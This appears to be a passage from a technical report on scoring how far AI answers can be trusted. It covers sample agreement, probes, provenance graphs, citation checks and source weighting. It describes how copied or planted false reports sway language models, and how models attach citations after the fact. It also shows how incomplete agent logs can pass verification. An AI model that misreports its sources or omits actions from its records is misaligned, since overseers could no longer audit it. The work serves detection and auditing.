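Agreement among ten samples was barely better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.535 in Mistral-7B and 0.516 in Qwen3-8B. But the test used only answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, 500 right and 500 wrong per model. Samples mostly agree on questions that a model answers confidently, so agreement varied little across the tested answers. The table with these AUROCs lists precision-recall areas of 0.98 and 1.00 for agreement, which are incompatible with such low AUROCs on a balanced sample, so at least one set of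 figures must be wrong.

Agreement does much better when measured over all answers. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested four other trained models on trivia questions and found that semantic entropy had AUROCs from 0.75 to 0.88.

The confident errors made up 5 to 16% of all errors made by Huang and colleagues' trained models. An operator can't ignore them, because they are the errors most likely to pass a threshold. The token probabilities still held some information about them. On the same confident answers, the spread of the model's final probabilities detected errors with an AUROC of 0.69 in Mistral-7B and 0.73 in Qwen3-8B.

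### Why later claims look certain

In a long answer, one error can lead the model to make later errors consistently. Suppose the claimant's letter is dated June 1 and the model is unsure whether she has 30, 60 or 14 days to appeal. It samples "You have 30 days" and continues, "so your appeal must arrive by July 1." The model computes each new token from all the text so far, including its own mistakes, so once it has written "30 days", it can reach July 1 by simple arithmetic.

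The rule for combining entropies expresses this exactly:

H(deadline, date) = H(deadline) + H(date | deadline)

The second term is the uncertainty about the date once the deadline is known. In the appeal example, the first term is 0.80 nats and the second is close to 0. Almost all the uncertainty is therefore at the first claim, and the second claim looks certain although it is just as wrong.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looked for this pattern in long answers from the Qwen3 family of models. A Claude model with web search marked each claim as supported or unsupported. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the entropy of the next token rose from 0.57 nats just before the first unsupported claim to 1.39 at its start, then fell by half that increase within one token. Unsupported claims also tended to cluster. In answers that contained both kinds, the next claim was unsupported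 29% of the time after a supported claim and 50% of the time after an unsupported one. Some of this clustering may occur because a model knows less about certain parts of a topic.

Chakrabarti then computed the semantic entropy of unsupported claims in four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Entropy was 28 to 34% lower for claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first unsupported claim. In the largest model, it was 0.255 nats for first claims and 0.167 nats for follow-on claims. There were also nearly four times as many follow-on claims (10,900) as first claims (2,858).

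However, the effect of earlier text can't fully explain that drop. The semantic entropy came from 25 fresh answers to the original prompt, which the model wrote without seeing the earlier false claim. Software sorted these answers by whether they supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither, and computed the entropy of the three groups. If none of the 25 mentions a claim, they all fall into the last group and the entropy is 0, the same as if they had all supported it. The entropy may therefore drop because later claims concern details that the fresh answers leave out. Chakrabarti also doesn't compare these scores with those of true claims. If the entropy of true claims falls just as much later in an answer, the detector may distinguish true claims from false ones as well there as it does earlier.

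Designers can choose how to score a claim that other sampled answers don't mention, and the yes-or-no variant of SelfCheckGPT counts the omission against the claim. A system that questions each claim separately can leave the rest of the answer out of the prompt, so the earlier text doesn't influence the result. In the appeal example, uncertainty about the deadline would then also show up in the model's answers about the date. This doesn't help if the model has learned the wrong deadline.

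### Asking a different model

Another model may not have learned the same falsehood. For an operator, the important number is how often the second model repeats the first one's wrong answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) builds a measure of this from two parts:

shared wrong answers = J × E

J is the share of questions that both models get wrong, among those that at least one of the two gets wrong. E is how often their answers match when both are wrong.

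Suppose at least one of two models is wrong on each of 100 questions. Only the first model is wrong on 30, only the second is wrong on another 30, and both are wrong on the remaining 40. They give the same wrong answer on 30 of those 40. Then J is 40/100 = 0.4, E is 30/40 = 0.75, and their product is 0.3. The first model has made 70 errors. Comparing its answers with the second model's exposes 40 of them but misses the 30 where both gave the same wrong answer.

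Models that get a question wrong can be very likely to give the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found substantial agreement on wrong answers, including on questions with three wrong options, where random choices would match only a third of the time. Two closely related Llama models matched on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, which is a reason to choose a second model that differs in both. But more accurate models shared more errors too, so an operator who picks a strong second model to avoid false alarms may get a weaker check on the first.

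The Colombian law test also had 15 models vote on each answer. The vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* concludes that consensus can't improve reliability. The result supports that conclusion for choosing an answer by simple majority, but not for a trust score, which uses disagreement as a warning. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, so unanimous errors were rare. A system that flagged every answer without unanimous agreement would miss very few errors, but one weak model could cause it to flag any right answer.

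Evidence from other tasks is harder to apply. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini over 568 questions. Earlier research typically found 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Part of any such correlation comes from the events themselves, since a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. On 500 calculation tasks, *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) found a correlation of 0.65 between the answer patterns of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, and lower values for most pairs that included Gemini 2.5 Flash. This indicates how far models succeed and fail on the same tasks, so it is better evidence about J than about E.

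None of these results gives a general figure for how many stable errors a second model would expose. An operator can measure this by running both models on a calibration set and counting the wrong answers they share. In the appeal case, they could share many if both learned from the same outdated pages. Their agreement on "30 days" would then be another case of source dependence, with the copies hidden in the training data.

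### Reading the model's internal state

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input and predicts whether its answer will be right. It learns from answers that someone has already marked right or wrong, so it can pick up signs of error that don't appear as disagreement.

Phillips and colleagues built probes for four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and used logistic regression to combine each probe with semantic entropy. The case for combining them is clearest in Qwen3 4B. On trivia questions, many of its answers, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of exactly 0, so no threshold on semantic entropy could separate them. The probe gave these answers different scores and often rated the wrong ones as riskier.

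The table gives the AUROC of semantic entropy alone, followed by the AUROC with the probe added.

| Model | Trivia | Biomedical questions | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 → 0.863 | 0.737 → 0.702 | 0.688 → 0.666 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 → 0.910 | 0.717 → 0.722 | 0.648 → 0.681 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 → 0.785 | 0.777 → 0.761 | 0.701 → 0.789 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 → 0.796 | 0.811 → 0.791 | 0.772 → 0.628 |

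The probe helped in five of the 12 cases and hurt in seven. Phillips and colleagues conclude that the combination generally improves on entropy scores, but this holds more clearly for the two scores that need less computation than for semantic entropy. Each test used only about 150 questions, so most of the differences in the table are too small to mean much. The large drop for Ministral on medical exam questions is still concerning, because the probe alone scored only 0.569 there, yet the regression gave it enough weight to make the combination worse than the stronger signal alone. One likely reason is that the regression and the probe were trained on the same questions, and a probe looks more reliable on its training questions.

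AUROC may also understate the probe's benefit, because it covers all answers and the probe matters most for those on which the samples agree. On biomedical questions, a system using only Ministral's entropy scores had to decline nearly everything to bring the error rate among accepted answers down to 15%. Adding the probe let it reach 15% without declining nearly everything. Huang and colleagues also trained probes on confident answers alone, using several versions of Mistral-7B, and got AUROCs from 0.73 to 0.82. Agreement performed close to chance on such answers.

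Probes need access to the model's activations, which a customer who uses a model through a company's interface usually doesn't have. They also need training answers already marked right or wrong. Phillips and colleagues trained a separate probe for each model and set of questions, so their results don't show how well a probe works on a new subject. Their probes read the activations before the model writes its answer. Such a probe can learn that the model is often wrong about appeal deadlines, but it can't see which answer the model gives, so it would give "30 days" and "60 days" the same score.

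### Bringing in outside text

Outside sources can contradict a falsehood that a model always repeats. Ganesh and colleagues tested part of this by retrieving Wikipedia text with a keyword search and adding it to the prompts. Many more answers became both right and stable. Some stable errors also became unstable, because different paraphrases of a prompt retrieved different documents.

In one case, Llama3-8B-Instruct without retrieval consistently chose a text that said a bar owner named Tarracino retired in 1992. With retrieval, it chose the correct year, 1989, but only when the paraphrase brought up the right document. The chance that two paraphrases produced the same answer fell from 0.82 to 0.45. Ganesh and colleagues count this instability as a drawback of retrieval, but it partly helps a trust score because the disagreement reveals an error that consistent answers had hidden.

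The same process can also lead the model away from correct answers and cause false alarms. In another case, a vague prompt made the search return unrelated documents, and the model began to abandon a correct answer. The team didn't check the software's paraphrases, so some may also have changed the meaning of the prompts.

Retrieval exposes a stable error only if some searches return a document with the right answer. If every rewording of the appeal question brings up the three unofficial pages and misses the office's own page, the assistant will still answer "30 days" every time and will now have sources that support it.

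## What can a record of an answer's sources show?

Retrieved pages can support a wrong answer, so an operator needs to know which pages the system used and whether they justify what it told the claimant. A provenance record stores this information in a form that software can search. Many designs build on PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C).

### Entities, activities and agents

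W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) describes how something came about in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a saved web page. An activity, such as a search, takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, an organization or a program.

Named links connect the items in a source record. The line "used(search1, question1)" means that a search used a question, and "wasGeneratedBy(page1, search1)" means that the search produced a saved page. Other links connect an entity to an earlier one it came from, or to the agent responsible for it. The links point back in time, so a reader can start at an answer and follow them to its sources.

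An entity has fixed aspects, so each version of a web page is a separate entity. If the benefits office extends its deadline from 30 to 60 days in March, the February and April versions of its page are different entities, even though they have the same address.

The derivation link needs more care than the others because an activity can use one entity and produce another without the first affecting the second. The standard's example is a painter who mixes paint but never applies it to the canvas. Similarly, software can log that a model received a page in its prompt, but that doesn't establish that the page affected the answer.

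PROV is older than today's chatbots and has no special categories for prompts or model responses. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. It treats each model call as an activity that uses a prompt and a particular model, including settings such as temperature, and produces a response. Each tool call is also an activity, linked to the data it used and to any model calls that informed it. Once developers add a short marker to each tool and wrap the model in a small program, the software records prompts, responses and tool results automatically.

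The team applied this to a metal 3D-printing project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in which GPT-4o chooses settings for each layer from simulation results. Each choice influences the next, so one mistake can spread through later layers. The graph lets a researcher trace a bad choice back to its prompt and sensor data. The team calls its evaluation preliminary, and the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development.

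### The appeal answer as a graph

Suppose the assistant put all four retrieved pages into its prompt. Page A is the unofficial page that gives 30 days, pages B and C are copies of it, and page D is the office's own page, which correctly gives 60. The record then contains these links:

| From | Link | To | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | used | Claimant's question | Logged |
| Saved pages A to D | wasGeneratedBy | Search | Logged |
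| Prompt | wasDerivedFrom | Question and pages A to D | Logged |
| Each of ten model runs | used | Prompt | Logged |
| Each sample | wasGeneratedBy | Its model run | Logged |
| Vote | used | Ten samples | Logged |
| Answer "30 days" | wasGeneratedBy | Vote | Logged |
| Search, model runs and vote | wasAssociatedWith | Assistant | Logged |
| Page D | wasAttributedTo | Benefits office | Inferred from the web address |
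| Pages B and C | wasDerivedFrom | Page A | Inferred by comparing the texts |
| Answer "30 days" | wasDerivedFrom | Page A | Declared in the model's citation |
| Page A | supports | Answer "30 days" | Inferred by reading both |
| Page D | contradicts | Answer "30 days" | Inferred by reading both |

The last column uses the three types of link distinguished in the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Software logs some links as events happen, a person or model infers others afterward, and the system being recorded declares the rest. The survey treats declared links as the weakest evidence, because a model can cite a page that doesn't support its claim.

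PROV has no equivalent of "supports" or "contradicts", the two links that matter most for judging whether "30 days" is right. It records how things came about and doesn't compare what they mean. A complete log contains the texts, but someone still has to compare them.

### Four checks on a citation

A system can check a citation at four levels, each harder than the one before. The table applies them to the assistant's citation of page A.

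| Check | How to settle it | Result for page A |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | Lookup | Yes |
| It opens and hasn't changed | Web request and hash | Yes |
| It is about the subject | Judgment by a model or person | Yes |
| The cited passage supports the claim | Judgment by a model or person | Yes |

A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. The system stores the page's hash when it retrieves the page, and anyone can later compute the hash again. If the two match, the page almost certainly has not changed. A mismatch shows that something changed, but not whether it was the date in the footer or an important deadline. If the system also keeps a copy of the page, an auditor can see which words changed.

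### Does the source exist?

Real references contain abbreviations, missing fields and small errors, which can make them harder to look up. In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how well software handles such references. They collected 3,356 references from real manuscripts and records, 467 of them fake or seriously wrong. They also built a synthetic set of 6,086 references and made 2,500 of them wrong by altering titles, authors, venues, dates or identifiers.

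Their own pipeline extracts each reference's details and looks for them among references it has already verified. If it finds no match, it searches the web and then scholarly databases. A model compares the details with the evidence, and the pipeline marks a reference as fake if no matching work exists or an important detail is wrong. The table gives the share of fake references each system missed and the share of genuine ones it wrongly flagged.

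| System | Missed, synthetic | False alarms, synthetic | Missed, real | False alarms, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit pipeline | 3% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9% | 0% | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% | 94% | 25% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25% | 14% | 25% | 14% |
| GPTZero, a commercial checker | 28% | 17% | 28% | 47% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that the synthetic set is a good substitute for real references. Gemini 3 Pro's results fit that conclusion, but GPT-5.2 raised no false alarms on the synthetic set and flagged nearly half of the genuine references in the real set. Operators should therefore test a checker on references from their own systems. The general-purpose models may also have done badly because they didn't search. When the team tried such models through their web interfaces, the models did not reliably search even when explicitly told to.

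Even the best system, the CiteAudit pipeline, raised false alarms. In the test on real references, a quarter of those it flagged were genuine. The pipeline also checks only that a cited work exists and that the reference gives its details correctly, so a genuine paper on an unrelated subject would pass as the source for an appeal deadline.

### Does it support the claim?

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) checked whether cited links work and whether the pages are relevant and support the claims. They gave 130 research questions to 14 models, which searched the web and wrote reports with links. Software paired each sentence with the pages it cited and downloaded those pages. A language model judged whether each page was on the same topic as the sentence and, separately, whether it supported the sentence's facts.

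| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open model) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |
| Average of the 11 commercial models | 98% | 89% | 55% |

A provenance signal that only counted working links would give these commercial models an average score of 0.98, but the judge found support for 55% of their cited claims. Also checking whether the cited pages are relevant closes little of that gap. About half of GPT-5.4's relevant citations failed to support the claim, assuming that every page that supported a claim was also relevant.

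The 45% that failed were not all false claims. The judge failed a citation if the page contradicted the facts, left them out or was unclear about them, so a true sentence with a poorly chosen link also failed. Some failures may also come from the pairing rule, which applied a link at the end of a passage to all the preceding sentences that had no link of their own, even though the writer might have meant it only for the last one. The team calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, which is few compared with the 2,159 link checks for GPT-5.4 alone. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but these problems are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 40 points between the share of links that worked and the share that supported the facts.

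Citations were worse when models searched more. With at most two tool calls, the linked pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's cited claims and 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's. With up to 150 calls, those figures fell to 17% and 58%. (The paper's "42%" average drop is in percentage points.) Over the same range, more than 92% of links worked and more than 92% of pages were relevant, so an operator who monitored only those two figures would have missed the decline. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models confuse facts when they have to combine many sources. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't separate this effect from other effects of a longer search.

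### Four measures for a whole answer

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose four measures of how easy it is to audit a research report written by AI:

- **Coverage** is the share of claims that a reader can trace all the way back to sources.
- **Soundness** is the share of citations in which the source supports the claim. Software scores each claim-source pair for entailment and counts the pairs above a chosen threshold.
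- **Contradiction transparency** is the number of conflicts between sources that the system reports, divided by the number that exist.
- **Audit effort** is the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim, given the record and the cited sources.

The appeal answer makes one claim, "30 days", and cites page A. A reader can trace the claim to page A, so coverage is 1. Page A does give 30 days, so soundness is also 1. But page D conflicts with pages A, B and C, and the assistant mentions none of these three conflicts, so contradiction transparency is 0. Only contradiction transparency reveals a problem, because the other two ratios depend only on sources the assistant cited.

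Contradiction transparency is also the hardest to compute, because someone must first find every existing conflict to get the denominator. If there are none, the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. The measure also misses conflicts with pages that the search never retrieved. If the search had missed page D, there would have been no conflict to report.

Rasheed and colleagues illustrate the measures with an invented answer that has three claims and four sources. Without links between claims and evidence, the answer scores 0.33 for coverage, 0.25 for soundness and 0 for contradiction transparency. With them, it scores 1 on all three. The paper explains the 0.25 in two incompatible ways, as one valid citation out of four and as one traceable claim out of four, although the answer has only three claims. The example shows what the team wants to measure, but it is not evidence that detailed records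 make real systems more accurate. The team also suggests estimating audit effort from the number of steps and sources behind a claim. This estimate would be easy to compute, but one dense legal page can take longer to check than five simple ones.

### What a signature proves

All these checks assume that nobody has altered the record. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, rank protection in four levels. At the lowest, anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace. The next level is an append-only log, which prevents people from deleting or reordering entries. Above that is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

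h_i = H(entry_i, h_(i−1))

Changing an old entry changes its hash, so it no longer matches the value used in the next entry. At the highest level, the operator also signs the entries with a secret key, so an outsider can verify who signed them without relying on the original system. *VCT* (2026) uses linked hashes for chatbot transcripts, treating each question and its response as one entry.

Tamper-evident records can add little delay. In tests by Nian and colleagues, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. Such protection is still rare. Only two of the approaches Nian and colleagues surveyed had tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records, and Wang and colleagues found no mention of such protection in the descriptions of the systems they reviewed, including PROV-AGENT.

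A valid signature proves that the signed entry hasn't changed since someone with the key signed it, but the content may still be false. If the office signs an entry with the answer "30 days" and a link to page A, the signature will verify even though the deadline is wrong.

Signatures also can't prove that a log is complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives a constructed example in which a signed, hash-chained log lists three emails from an AI agent, while the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The log still passes verification because the fourth email was never recorded, so its absence doesn't break the hash chain.

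Zhao and colleagues turn this into a short proof. Suppose an operator wants to show that the assistant consulted the office's own page before every answer about deadlines, and the only evidence is the operator's log. In one possible history, the assistant always did so. A second history is identical except that the assistant also gave one answer about deadlines without consulting the page, and the operator left that answer out of the log. The log is the same in both histories, so any rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict in both. Confirming the statement would be wrong in the second history, so a rule that never makes mistakes can't confirm it in either. Signing the log doesn't help, because the signatures would be identical too.

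The remedy is a second record that the operator doesn't control. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers added 28 omissions and fabrications to an agent's records. A hash chain kept by the software that ran the agent flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. An outside party can also hold a copy of the latest hash, which prevents the operator from rebuilding the whole chain unnoticed. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that the integrity checks on Amazon's activity log for cloud customers rely on trusting Amazon, which fails when Amazon is a party to the dispute. A claimant who missed her deadline would have the same problem if only the benefits office kept the log.

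From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require automatic event logs for high-risk uses, such as assessing who is eligible for essential public benefits. But Zhao and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't specify which records would be enough to prove a particular claim.

### Answers from memory and citations added afterward

If the assistant answers without searching, the record contains the question, the prompt and the model version, but no source. The answer came from patterns the model learned in training, and the record can't connect it to particular training documents. A scoring system can then rely on consistency or treat the missing source as a warning, which would flag many correct answers. It can also search for a supporting page afterward, which helps check the answer but doesn't show where the answer came from.

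Even a page that was in the prompt may have played no part in the answer. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the model had the document, the document supports the statement, and the document helped cause the model to write that statement. A model that already knows Berlin is the capital of Germany can state this from memory and then cite any document that agrees. The output looks the same as if the model had taken the fact from the document. The paper reported that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful in this way.

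*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeats the experiment with a control that the original lacked. A model answers a question from five passages and cites one for each sentence. The researchers then copy four words from one sentence of the answer into a passage the model did not cite for it, and ask the question again. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article it first cited was still available.

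When the words went into a passage that the answer hadn't cited at all, the citation moved in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on one based on other web pages. In another version of the test, the altered passage was one that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The model cited that passage somewhere in its new answer 79 to 90% of the time, compared with 100% in the control without the added words, so the high rate isn't evidence that the words attracted citations.

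Khan and Bhuyan's test suggests that adding a few matching words to a passage can redirect a citation without changing the answer. They conclude that roughly one in seven citations on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful, but this goes somewhat further than the test supports, because the added words can make the altered passage look like real support for the claim. Three versions of the model trained with rewards for correct answers behaved much like the original, though the test could reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more.

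Research on a model's internal workings supports this. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on simple questions, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They copied internal activations from one run into the other to see which changed the model's tendency to cite. That tendency depended heavily on whether the same name, such as "Uganda", appeared in both the question and the document. Activations at the answer word were not among the strongest influences. The decision to cite may therefore be partly separate from the process that produces the answer, at least in this small model on questions about single facts.

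An operator can test whether a source affected the answer by removing it and running the question again. In the appeal case, removing page A alone would show little, because its copies also give 30 days. If the assistant still answers "30 days" after the operator removes all three, it probably relied on memory. This test helps someone investigate why the system failed. For a trust score, it matters more whether reliable evidence supports the claim, because a good source can confirm an answer that the model reached another way.

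### When the source is wrong

Wallat and colleagues note that a model can cite a source accurately and still be wrong because the source is wrong. For example, Page A passes all four checks, but the claimant still gets the wrong deadline.

The record can help here if it includes who published each page and when. Moghaddam (2026), in *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, proposes software that rejects any AI-drafted claim unless it links to evidence from an approved type of source or is labeled as an assumption for a person to approve. The software also requires links to the model version, the prompt version, the retrieved documents and any human edits. If the benefits office approved only its own pages, the software would reject page A as evidence, and "30 days" could not reach the claimant without a caseworker's approval. The software would still accept a wrong deadline if the office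 had forgotten to update its own page.

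## How are agreement and sources combined, and can planted sources fool the result?

A benefits office can limit its assistant to its own pages, but a system that searches more widely needs a rule for weighing sources against one another and against the model's own answers to produce one score. Copied pages can distort that score, as can pages planted to change the answer.

### Three ways to combine the signals

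The simplest rule uses fixed weights:

trust score = w × consistency + (1 − w) × provenance

The averaging rule in the appeal example sets w to 0.5. It assumes that the two signals use comparable scales and that a high value of one can make up for a low value of the other. The second assumption is risky. If all samples agree, the consistency signal is 1, so a provenance signal of only 0.3 is enough to reach the threshold of 0.65. A falsehood the model has learned can easily produce those values.

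*Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li and Chen, 2026) uses fixed weights to choose documents, with 0.6 for a document's trust score and 0.4 for its relevance to the question. In a test on one dataset, any trust weight between 0.5 and 0.8 worked about equally well, so a fixed rule may not need precise tuning.

A logistic regression learns the weights from answers that someone has already marked right or wrong:

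P(right) = σ(b₀ + b₁ × consistency + b₂ × provenance)

Here σ is the function from the earlier training loss, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Suppose training gives b₀ = −3, b₁ = 2 and b₂ = 4. The answer "30 days" then scores 0.80 if the system counts every page and 0.60 if it merges the copies. These scores can serve as probabilities if new questions resemble the labeled ones. The formula assumes that a given rise in one signal always changes the log-odds by the same amount, whatever the other signal's value.

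If the training answers involve a typical amount of copying, the regression will give page counts less weight. But it will apply that lower weight to every question, including those where three pages are independent. Adding the number of distinct origins as a separate input can avoid this.

*InterpDetect* (2025) comes close to this approach. It trains a classifier on 7,799 labeled pieces of text, using signals of how much a response draws on the retrieved text and how much on the model's own knowledge. Using signals from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the classifier detected that model's errors about as well as RefChecker, an established checker. Learned weights can also fail, as they often did when Phillips and colleagues added a probe to semantic entropy.

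The remaining approach is a weighted vote. Each source *i* supports an answer y_i, and its vote counts according to its reliability v_i:

score(a) = Σ_i v_i 1(y_i = a)

This assumes that someone can estimate each source's reliability, that a source is as reliable on this question as on others, and that sources make their errors independently, which is false when they copy one another.

### The appeal deadline as a calculation

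Suppose that 30 and 60 days are the only possible deadlines and are equally likely before the search. An unofficial page is right 70% of the time and the office's own page 95% of the time. A plain vote gives 30 days, 3 to 1. If all four pages make errors independently, the chances of seeing these four pages are:

- if 30 days is correct, 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.01715
- if 60 days is correct, 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.02565

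Dividing the second number by the sum of both gives 60 days a probability of about 0.60.

But pages B and C are copies of page A. Counting the three pages as one source gives 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 for 30 days and 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285 for 60 days. The probability of 60 days is then about 0.89.

The same calculation can be done as a weighted vote, where each source's weight is the logarithm of its odds of being right. An unofficial page gets ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 and the official page gets ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94, so the official page counts as much as about three and a half unofficial ones. If the search found one more copy and the system counted it as independent, the probability of 60 days would drop to 0.39 and the claimant would get the wrong deadline.

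The calculation can also include the model's own samples. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time on such questions, and seven of its samples give 30 days while two give 60. Counting its most common answer, 30 days, as one piece of evidence lowers the probability of 60 days from 0.89 to 0.84. Counting these nine samples as independent pieces of evidence lowers it from 0.89 to 0.52.

Even one vote for the model may be too many if it read the pages first, because its answer then partly copies page A. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that repeated samples, or agents sharing a model or a document collection, may provide much less independent information than their number suggests. An operator can get a more independent vote by asking the model without showing it the pages, although page A may also have been in its training data.

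### What is a partial copy worth?

Counting a group of pages once is exactly right only if they are complete copies. If the author of page B had read page A but had also phoned the office, page B would add some evidence. A standard formula covers sources whose errors are normally distributed, with equal variance and a correlation of ρ between any two of them. Then *k* sources are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

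independent ones. Three sources are worth 3 if ρ is 0, 1.5 if it is 0.5 and 1 if it is 1.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, worked out exact weights for questions with two possible answers. Three agreeing reports from one source, each right 65% of the time, count as much as 1.70 independent reports if their correlation is 0.3, and 1.27 if it is 0.6.

The team then tested whether it helps to tell models to count each source once. In 2,976 invented cases, four models saw six reports from two sources and gave a probability with and without the instruction. When reports from the same source erred independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their probabilities went from almost exactly right to typically off by about 0.21. The instruction also made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when reports were independent,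 but it improved accuracy by about the same amount when they were complete copies.

An operator therefore shouldn't add this instruction to every prompt. The prompts in the experiment also stated how reliable the reports were and how much they depended on one another, information that real search results don't provide.

### Finding the copies

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) measured copying in 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019. Their software compared overlapping five-word sequences and linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample contained only about 28% of the collection and left out many matching articles.

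Among 150 of the linked pairs, 52 carried the same news agency story, 40 came from outlets with the same owner and 22 were other licensed content. Another 27 were false matches, all involving shared boilerplate such as login pages. Removing boilerplate before the comparison eliminated most of them and left the overall share at 18.9%.

Matching word sequences works poorly on paraphrases. The software recognized 92% of reprints that the team had edited the way newspapers edit agency stories, but none of 200 articles that a language model had rewritten. Metales and colleagues therefore measured the share of names in a later report that are missing from the earlier one. A rewrite introduces few new names, while independent reporting usually introduces several. This test separated rewrites from independent reports almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, but it recognized only 17% of real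 articles that came from the same source as an earlier one.

A language model can also group sources by where their evidence comes from. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) prompts a model to identify each source's "evidence root", the place its support ultimately comes from. Two pages that republish the same press release share a root, while separate interviews, measurements or datasets count as different roots.

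Without help, many models don't account for sources that copy each other. Metales and colleagues gave four models false claims about invented people, supported either by one report or by identical reports from three outlets. The table shows how often each model accepted the 80 claims.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
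| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two small models treated copies as confirmation and ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no statistically significant change when it saw copies (64% to 76%), and it always followed the note. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, so in this test the number of copies had little relation to whether a claim was true. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) also found that paraphrased repetition can sway answers and that larger models tend to be more stable.

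With small models, removing copied reports before the model sees them works better than adding a note. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into a stream of 15,084 real articles and showed the model only one report from each detected group of copies. Without this step, phi4 accepted between 57 and 67% of the lies. With it, phi4 accepted 9% of lies spread through exact copies, 14% of those spread through rewrites and 34% of those spread through rewrites with invented details. The share of true claims it accepted fell by 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2's acceptance of lies fell by similar amounts, but its acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points. Neither method helps when several outlets agree on the same lie without copying each other, which the team calls an open problem.

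### Learning which sources to trust

The appeal calculation took the accuracy of each page as given. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate it by comparing sources with one another. Retrieval-augmented generation means that a model answers with the help of retrieved documents, and the team calls its version RA-RAG. It works as follows:

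1. The model answers a set of test questions separately from each source's documents. The software replaces answers that the documents don't support with "I don't know".
2. The software groups answers with the same meaning and takes a vote in which every source has the same weight.
3. It estimates each source's reliability *w* as the share of its answers that match the winning ones, leaving out "I don't know".
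4. It gives the source a new weight of N × w − 1, where N is the largest possible number of different answers, and repeats the vote until the weights settle.

For a new question, RA-RAG checks sources from most to least reliable and stops once it has found four with relevant information. With 1,000 sources, this cut the text the model had to process by 99% and lowered accuracy only from 0.780 to 0.768.

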